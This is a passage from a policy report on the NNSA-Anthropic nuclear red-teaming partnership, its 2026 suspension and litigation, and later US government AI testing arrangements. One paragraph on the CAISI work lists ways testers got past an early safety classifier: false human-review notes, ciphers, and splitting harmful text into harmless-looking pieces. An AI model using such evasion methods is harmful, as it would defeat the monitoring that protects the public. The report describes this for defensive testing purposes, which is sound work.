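Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that a model installed on Pentagon systems is static, and that Anthropic can't view the prompts, change the model or shut it off. If NNSA's copy worked the same way, the agency could technically have kept testing it without Anthropic's help. But the model would have become outdated, and NNSA would have needed the company again to get the next one.

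In their court defense, the agencies described their orders as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI models. That description fits removing a chatbot from staff computers, but it is an odd one for halting work with the only company that had publicly let NNSA's weapons experts red-team its models.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Mondaq's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues* explains that Hegseth had based the supply-chain designation on two laws, and that the San Francisco case dealt with one of them, along with the president's order and the ban on military contractors. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the designation under the other law.

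The San Francisco case matters most for NNSA. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from enforcing it or anything they had done in response, and from "maintaining" any instruction that carried it out. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*, a law firm client alert, lists the Department of Energy among the agencies bound by the injunction. DOE posted the injunction on its website. Lin delayed the injunction's effect for seven days, so NNSA's pause could lawfully have lasted until 2 April, about a month.

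After that date, NNSA could no longer rely on the president's post to keep its stop-work orders in force, but it could still end the work for its own reasons. Lin wrote that the injunction restored the earlier position and left agencies free to take any lawful step they could have taken on 27 February. An agency that stopped testing Claude because it lacked the money, or preferred to test another company's model, would have complied with the injunction.

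On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She considered each agency separately and found that five, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, had taken only interim steps. She treated the Energy Department's order, like those of Treasury and State, as final and unlawful. NNSA had described its action as a pause, but Lin treated it as a termination. It is the only Energy Department action she describes in her account of how the agencies carried out the ban, so her finding against the department appears to rest on it.

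The Washington court, however, ruled against Anthropic on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a 2–1 majority found the second designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the ruling covers the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, so the ruling does not directly stop it from testing Claude. But the weapons laboratories also work on projects for the Pentagon, and the designation could keep Claude out of those.

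Lin's March injunction against the government-wide ban was still in force when the Washington court ruled, but that ruling makes it less secure. The government had appealed the injunction, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court decided. The majority there rejected the retaliation argument, on which much of Lin's reasoning depends.

### Did the testing start again?

Public sources do not establish whether the partnership has resumed. Lin's August account of the agencies' actions covers the stop-work orders but not whether NNSA withdrew them. Anthropic has not announced a resumption.

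There is reason to think some work resumed. The injunction removed the legal basis for the pause, and ignoring it would have risked contempt of court. Relations with the White House also improved quickly, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) credits the White House with leading the improvement. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview before letting outsiders use it, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying Mythos around then. Since the government wanted to use the company's most dangerous model, it had little reason to refuse to test it.

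The evidence on the other side is mostly that the system cards stopped mentioning NNSA. The first card to omit it, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out ten days before the ban, so the ban can't explain that omission, though it might explain later ones. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April, five days after the injunction took effect. NNSA had no ordinary opportunity to test that model before the card appeared, unless it had begun testing before March or did so in those five days.

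The stop-work orders probably lapsed in April, but the red-teaming may not have resumed as before. If it did not, NNSA has examined none of the models Anthropic has released since, from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Those models matter most for the risk of nuclear misuse because they reason much better than the ones NNSA tested in the pilot.

### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

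On 12 June the government moved against Anthropic again, for a different reason. The Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after their release. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic said publicly that the concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use it to find software vulnerabilities and possibly exploit them.

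AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use, while Mythos 5 went only to US organizations that the federal government had approved. No published list shows whether NNSA is one of them.

The restrictions concerned hacking, with no sign of a connection to nuclear testing. They also applied to foreign nationals, whereas the people who red-team Claude with weapons knowledge need US security clearances. For 18 days, though, NNSA could not have tested either model through an ordinary customer account. Any copy on a classified system may have been unaffected.

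The supply-chain dispute was still causing trouble for other agencies. Nextgov, which published *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026), also ran a June headline that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the surviving designation covers it in a way it doesn't cover NNSA.

The June episode matters more because it showed that Commerce could restrict a model without an agreement with Anthropic. Commerce acted on a private company's research and had both models offline for everyone within about a day. NNSA has no published role in approving releases, but if it found that a Claude model could really help someone build a weapon, it could presumably take the finding to Commerce and get the same result, whatever its agreement with Anthropic allowed.

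### What Anthropic kept

A stop-work order could not undo what NNSA had already shared. Anthropic had the list of nuclear risk indicators and the classifier, which runs on Anthropic's own systems without day-to-day government support. Neither side has published the terms on which NNSA supplied the list, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have to return it if the agreement ended.

Without NNSA's corrections, the classifier would slowly get worse. Anthropic could still fix false alarms on its own, because it can tell when a user is a student or a news reader. It would struggle to notice new kinds of dangerous question, since that takes someone who knows how weapons are made. The nuclear analysts that Anthropic was recruiting in July might help with this, though not with classified knowledge.

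Test results lose their value much faster, because each new model needs its own test and Anthropic had none to fall back on.

NNSA also kept its red-teaming methods, which its staff could use on another company's model. In its August 2025 announcement, *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic said it hoped any developer could copy its arrangement with NNSA. If others did, the ban would have ended NNSA's insight into one leading company but not into the rest of the field.

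### An arrangement either side can leave

No law required the testing, so either party could have ended it at any time, but neither chose to. The president pulled NNSA out over Anthropic's disagreement with a different department, and the reasons he gave had nothing to do with nuclear risk. The partnership depended on Anthropic's whole relationship with the government, including parts that NNSA did not control.

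Anthropic could withdraw just as easily. By April it had removed nuclear weapons from the thresholds in its safety policy without explaining why, and it did not need NNSA's consent to do so.

Lin's rulings give the partnership limited protection. They bar the government from cutting off a company as punishment for its speech, but they don't require NNSA to test anything and can't make Anthropic hand over its next model. A court can make an agency lift a stop-work order, but it can't judge whether the agency then returns its best people to the project or neglects it.

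The ban also changes the incentives for other developers. A company that had never worked with NNSA had no nuclear work for the order to stop. Anthropic had let weapons experts examine its model and had held a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon's security agency after 18 months of vetting, but the government still labelled it a security risk. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, who warned when the order came out that "everyone loses in the end". A cautious executive at another company might conclude that working closely with the government gives it one more thing to take away. The executive could also conclude that avoiding such work offers little protection, since the June restrictions applied to products Anthropic sold on the open market, and staying away from NNSA would not have prevented them.

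Compelling developers to cooperate would fix only some of this. Before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions. Similar pressure might force a developer to submit a model for nuclear testing, but it would be much less likely to produce a second classifier, which would need the developer's willing help.

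Secrecy made the arrangement easier to end unnoticed. The spokesperson's statement in March mentioned only a review. The public knows about the stop-work orders because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its files. If the company had accepted the ban quietly, the last public description of the testing would have been a system card paragraph that said it was continuing.

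## Later government testing arrangements compared with the pilot

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it hoped the partnership could "serve as a blueprint" for any AI developer building similar safeguards with NNSA, and it thought other national security fields could copy the approach. US officials have set up several other testing arrangements since the pilot began in April 2024. Some closely resemble it, with government testers, a classified setting and voluntary company participation. Officials may have copied the pilot, or they may have faced the same problem and reached the same obvious answer.

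The evidence of imitation would be stronger if an official credited the pilot, or if a later arrangement included the partnership's most unusual step. In that step, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that staff without security clearances could see, and Anthropic used it to build a monitoring tool.

### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, six months into the pilot, President Biden made NNSA the government's lead tester of AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. He did so in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gave the agency a series of deadlines:

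- By 21 February 2025, NNSA had to seek to develop the ability to test models quickly and systematically, on classified and unclassified computers, including with Restricted Data.
- By 22 April 2025, it had to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving the model at the right classification level.
- By 21 July 2025, and every year after that, DOE had to send the president a summary of each evaluation, along with a judgement on whether the test methods were good enough.

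The memorandum required NNSA to do much more than Anthropic or NNSA has described in the pilot. NNSA had to test models without modification and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training) that might bring out more of their abilities. It also had to develop automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models into its own facilities quickly.

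The yearly summary had to include any steps needed to "prevent unauthorized disclosure of restricted data". Biden's officials evidently thought a commercial model might itself reveal nuclear secrets, a case that DOE's 2018 classification rules don't clearly address.

Biden called for the memorandum in October 2023, in the same order that told the Department of Energy (DOE) to build testing tools, so it would have appeared with or without the pilot. Parts of it resemble what people might request after putting a company's model on a classified computer and questioning it by hand. Neither the text nor the DOE release that welcomed it mentions the pilot, but this is weak evidence against a connection because Anthropic had not yet disclosed the work.

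The pilot may therefore have shaped the details of the memorandum, but it was not the reason for it. The memorandum may also have influenced the pilot. Anthropic disclosed the pilot three weeks after Biden signed the memorandum and said it would end in February 2025, the month of NNSA's first deadline.

DOE does not appear to have published any of the yearly summaries, so the public can't tell whether NNSA met the deadlines. The memorandum outlasted Biden's 2023 order by more than a year and was still in force when NNSA stopped work with Anthropic in March 2026. It didn't require NNSA to test Claude in particular, so the agency could have complied by testing another company's model.

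President Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military depend on single vendors. Neither complaint concerns testing AI for nuclear knowledge, but the provisions for that testing seem to have been cancelled with the rest of the memorandum.

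The public text of Trump's replacement, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), does not call for testing models for nuclear risk. It does direct the Secretary of Energy and others to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, which may include joint red-teaming, but their purpose is to protect American AI from theft and attack, not to find out what a model knows about weapons. Trump also called for a classified annex, which might cover testing models for nuclear risk.

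Trump also told agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy, but allowed exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". His February order against Anthropic had not distinguished between using a company's models and testing them. Under the new rules, an agency that ended its contract with a developer could ask to keep red-teaming the developer's models.

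### The AI Safety Institute, CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024, four months after NNSA began testing Claude. The companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* traces the work to Biden's 2023 order and to promises that leading developers had made to his administration. It doesn't mention NNSA. The agreements are unlikely to have come from the pilot, since OpenAI had no known part in it.

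Under Biden's memorandum two months later, the institute would lead unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own, while DOE would lead on nuclear risk. This split helps explain why Anthropic could summarise the institute's findings on biology in its system cards but had only NNSA's metrics for nuclear weapons.

The institute then brought the two halves together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, announced on 20 November 2024. The first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), DOE and ten of DOE's national laboratories. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists radiological and nuclear security first among the subjects the taskforce would test. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) announced that it was one of the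 ten.

TRAINS was announced six days after Anthropic disclosed the pilot, but the disclosure probably didn't prompt it. NIST presents the taskforce as a way of carrying out the October memorandum, and a taskforce across that many agencies takes longer than six days to set up. It is still the most likely route by which lessons from the pilot could have reached other testers, because it put DOE's laboratories in the same group as the institute's evaluators. The announcement doesn't describe any such exchange.

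The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that build on earlier partnerships and allow testing in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that are still unreleased. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across the government may take part.

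Anthropic has published far more detail about its side of this work than about its work with NNSA. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it gave CAISI and UK AISI versions of Claude ranging from fully protected to unprotected, documents on how the safeguards worked, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. At critical times, Anthropic and the two bodies spoke every day.

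Testers also told Anthropic that they could get past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. They hid harmful requests in ciphers and split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless on their own. One evasion method was so general that Anthropic rebuilt the safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic then published short descriptions of all these weaknesses.

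NNSA could not have sent back findings about weapons in the same way. But most of CAISI's findings concerned methods of evasion, and a report that ciphers defeat the nuclear classifier would reveal nothing about bombs. Such a test needs skilled hackers more than weapons designers. Anthropic hasn't said whether CAISI, NNSA or anyone else outside the company has tried to evade the nuclear classifier.

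The work with CAISI also reversed the roles from the nuclear partnership. Anthropic wrote the criteria, gave them to the government's testers and asked them to break the tool. Companies did this kind of ordinary security testing long before the pilot.

CAISI has published some of its own results, including evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. A *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office responded to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and asked two White House officials to let publication continue as far as possible. If the reports are right, CAISI's practice has moved closer to NNSA's. The senator linked the change to Trump's new emphasis on classified hacking tests, which has no apparent connection to the nuclear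 work.

### Other developers and the nuclear laboratories

NNSA does not appear to have named any developer other than Anthropic whose models it has red-teamed. The laboratories it oversees have worked with other developers, most closely OpenAI.

OpenAI wrote in its o1 system card that a comprehensive nuclear evaluation would require DOE's involvement. In January 2025 the company agreed to put o1 or a similar model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. It had already worked with Los Alamos to study whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI expected the new agreement to lead to wider safety work on CBRN risks, according to its *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025).

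By 28 August 2025, a week after Anthropic announced the classifier, OpenAI's models were running on Venado, which was by then on a classified network (NNSA, 2025). This let weapons scientists question a leading commercial model on a classified machine, which is most of what a nuclear red team needs.

But NNSA described the project as a way to speed up research, and neither NNSA nor OpenAI has reported using it to test what the models would tell someone trying to build a nuclear weapon. In February 2025, after signing the agreement, OpenAI repeated its caveat about needing DOE. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits earlier joint projects with improving AI safety and assessing o1's reasoning, but that description is too vague to show that they tested the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

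OpenAI said researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and help review how the laboratories used its models. This might ease the secrecy problem, because those researchers could lawfully see detailed nuclear results if NNSA chose to show them. They still could not lawfully share the details with colleagues who train the models.

The evidence for other developers is thinner:

- Google DeepMind and Microsoft have agreements with CAISI that allow classified testing. DOE's laboratories could join those tests through TRAINS, but NIST's announcement mentions no nuclear test of either company's models.
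- xAI has the same kind of agreement. Its 2025 model card for Grok 4 was clear that the company did not test for nuclear capabilities itself.
- Amazon had outside specialists run its nuclear tests, and the specialists it names come from a private consultancy.
- Meta has no publicly known nuclear test by NNSA. It has, however, released the weights of its Llama models, the files that let anyone run a copy.

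NNSA could secretly test an open-weight model such as Llama without contacting its developer or signing an agreement. Biden's memorandum had told the agency to prepare to move such models into its facilities. The public would probably never hear of such a test, because no company would report it in a system card.

The second half of the blueprint, a classifier that monitors conversations, would not work for models that people can download. Anthropic can run a classifier on Claude's traffic because the conversations pass through its systems, but a downloaded model can run on a private computer where nobody monitors its use.

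### Anthropic's offer to the Frontier Model Forum

The blueprint also depended on other companies taking it up. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and wrote that it was "making these resources available" to other leading developers. Anthropic didn't say whether the resources included NNSA's list of indicators, the test prompts, the classifier, or just an account of how the two sides had worked together.

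Anthropic would have needed NNSA's permission to share the list. A company that had it could build a classifier, but would still need weapons experts to supply example prompts and correct the labels. Anthropic seems to have understood this, since it described the blueprint as something other developers would carry out "in partnership with NNSA". Each new classifier would therefore take up NNSA's time, and the agency has never said publicly that it would give other developers the same help.

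Anthropic's post describes enough of the process for a developer to use the general method on its own, by writing warning signs from open sources, generating test prompts and training a classifier. But only NNSA can tell the developer which innocent-looking questions are cause for concern.

No member of the Forum appears to have announced a classifier based on NNSA's list, although the Forum's 2026 research update cites Anthropic's work. A company might have adopted one without saying so, because announcing a new way of monitoring users' conversations has little commercial appeal. But Anthropic gave its own classifier a good deal of publicity, and rivals with a similar tool would have had the same reason to mention it in their system cards.

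### Trump's June 2026 order on vetting before release

On 2 June 2026, three days before he cancelled Biden's memorandum, Trump signed an order on testing advanced models before their release. It concerns hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models".
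2. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies.
3. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose together which trusted partners get early access.

The order rules out any mandatory licence. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

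Only access is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result, because the government shares assessments "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that a company cannot see or contest the benchmark that decides whether its model gets the label.

Testing under the order is closer to the nuclear pilot than CAISI's work is. In both, an agency with secret information writes tests that the developer can't see and decides how much to tell the company afterwards. Anthropic could count on high-level metrics from NNSA, but the order doesn't guarantee developers any. Under the order, the government sees a model before its release, whereas both models named in the pilot were already on sale when Anthropic disclosed the pilot.

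The similarity probably comes from the subject. Detailed knowledge of how to break into computer systems is sensitive for much the same reason as knowledge of weapons, so the NSA would have wanted secret tests even if NNSA had not gone first. Anthropic does seem to have influenced the order, but the evidence points to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, rather than to its example as a partner. In May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) reported that the order was coming as the administration grappled with models such as Mythos.

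The order doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy is not among the agencies it names to lead or advise. NNSA could take part only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies. Thirty days is also the time Biden had given NNSA to finish an evaluation. If NNSA became able to work that fast, an evaluation of nuclear weapons knowledge could be done in the same period.

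The framework that puts the order into practice might contain more detail, but the White House has kept it secret. Officials discussed it with companies on 4 August 2026, and Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only companies that might take part would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the companies at the meeting agreed to this, and that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners had not been made public. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

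On the day of the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Those are most likely CAISI's, since CAISI had tested dozens of models, many more than NNSA is known to have tested.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but would not say which companies were taking part. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House had told developers the programme would exclude open-weight models. Biden's plan to test AI models for nuclear risks had included them.

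### Testing Mythos with the intelligence agencies

Of these later efforts, only the government's 2026 work with Claude Mythos Preview clearly brought Anthropic back into classified settings. In late April, less than two months after the stop-work orders, the NSA and CAISI had access to the model but the government's civilian cybersecurity agency did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

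In June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had used Mythos in a testing exercise, and that the model found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that the work was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organizations use Mythos to secure important software.

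Senator Mark Warner had given a more alarming account at a hearing on 11 June. Citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, Warner said that Mythos had needed only hours, rather than weeks, to break into nearly all of the government's classified systems. But the official who spoke to the AP said that finding a weakness within hours didn't mean Mythos could exploit it in that time. The official's version is more plausible, because Warner was repeating something heard from Rudd and retellings tend to lose that distinction. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

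The NNSA pilot tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. In this exercise, the intelligence agencies used Claude to examine their own computers, though as a by-product they must also have learned a good deal about what Mythos can do.

The AP doesn't report any connection with NNSA. Anthropic's experience of putting Claude on classified systems may have made the exercise easier to arrange. The company told Axios in 2024 that it believed the pilot was the first of its kind, and Axios took this as a sign of similar partnerships to come. But by 2026 Anthropic had also spent more than a year supplying Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Amazon and Palantir, which is more similar to the Mythos work.

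The public knows more about the outcome of this exercise than about the two years of testing Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge. Its information about the exercise came from a leak and a senator's remark, which disagree on the most important point.

### The arrangements side by side

The table treats Biden's memorandum as he planned it, since DOE hasn't published what it carried out.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who writes the tests | Who sees the results | What the developer gets back | What the public learns | Voluntary for the developer? |
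|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA pilot, from April 2024 | Top Secret cloud | NNSA | NNSA | High-level metrics and guidance | That the tests took place | Yes |
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 to June 2026 | NNSA facilities, classified and unclassified | NNSA | NNSA, the AI Safety Institute, the president | Warnings of serious danger, through the institute | Nothing required | Yes |
| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, from August 2024 | Not stated; classified systems allowed by 2026 | CAISI and other agencies | CAISI, other agencies, the developer | Detailed findings, in Anthropic's case | Summaries from developers; some CAISI reports, reportedly until June 2026 | Yes |
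| Trump's order, June 2026 | Not published | NSA and other agencies | NSA and other agencies | Assessments "as appropriate" | The order, but not the framework | Access is; the assessment isn't |
| Mythos with intelligence agencies, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Intelligence agencies, perhaps Anthropic | Not stated | An unnamed official's account and a senator's remark | Apparently |
| METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's own systems | METR | METR and Anthropic | METR's full report | METR's report, with narrow redactions | Yes |

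NNSA's most unusual contribution was a list of warning signs written so that a company could build on it. No later government arrangement is known to include such a list. Among the government arrangements in the table, developers learn most from testers with the fewest secrets of their own to protect.

### What METR can publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works under terms almost opposite to NNSA's. Anthropic announced in its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports.

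In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR released an original and an updated version, explained how they differed, and promised another if changes to Anthropic's report materially affected METR's opinion.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists the private evidence behind it. METR had read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company redacted from the public report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on evidence readers can't see.

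The difference in openness comes mainly from who owns the secrets. The private evidence METR sees belongs to Anthropic, so Anthropic can decide to release it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the secrets in a test of Claude's nuclear weapons knowledge belong to the government, and no agreement between Anthropic and NNSA could release them, so even terms like METR's would not let NNSA publish Claude's answers or the reasons for a score.

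NNSA could more easily copy METR's practice of describing its evidence. It could publish a signed conclusion about a model, state what kind of access it had, and mark the parts that rest on classified material. Readers would still have to trust the agency on those parts, but they would no longer have to rely on Anthropic for an account of what NNSA did.
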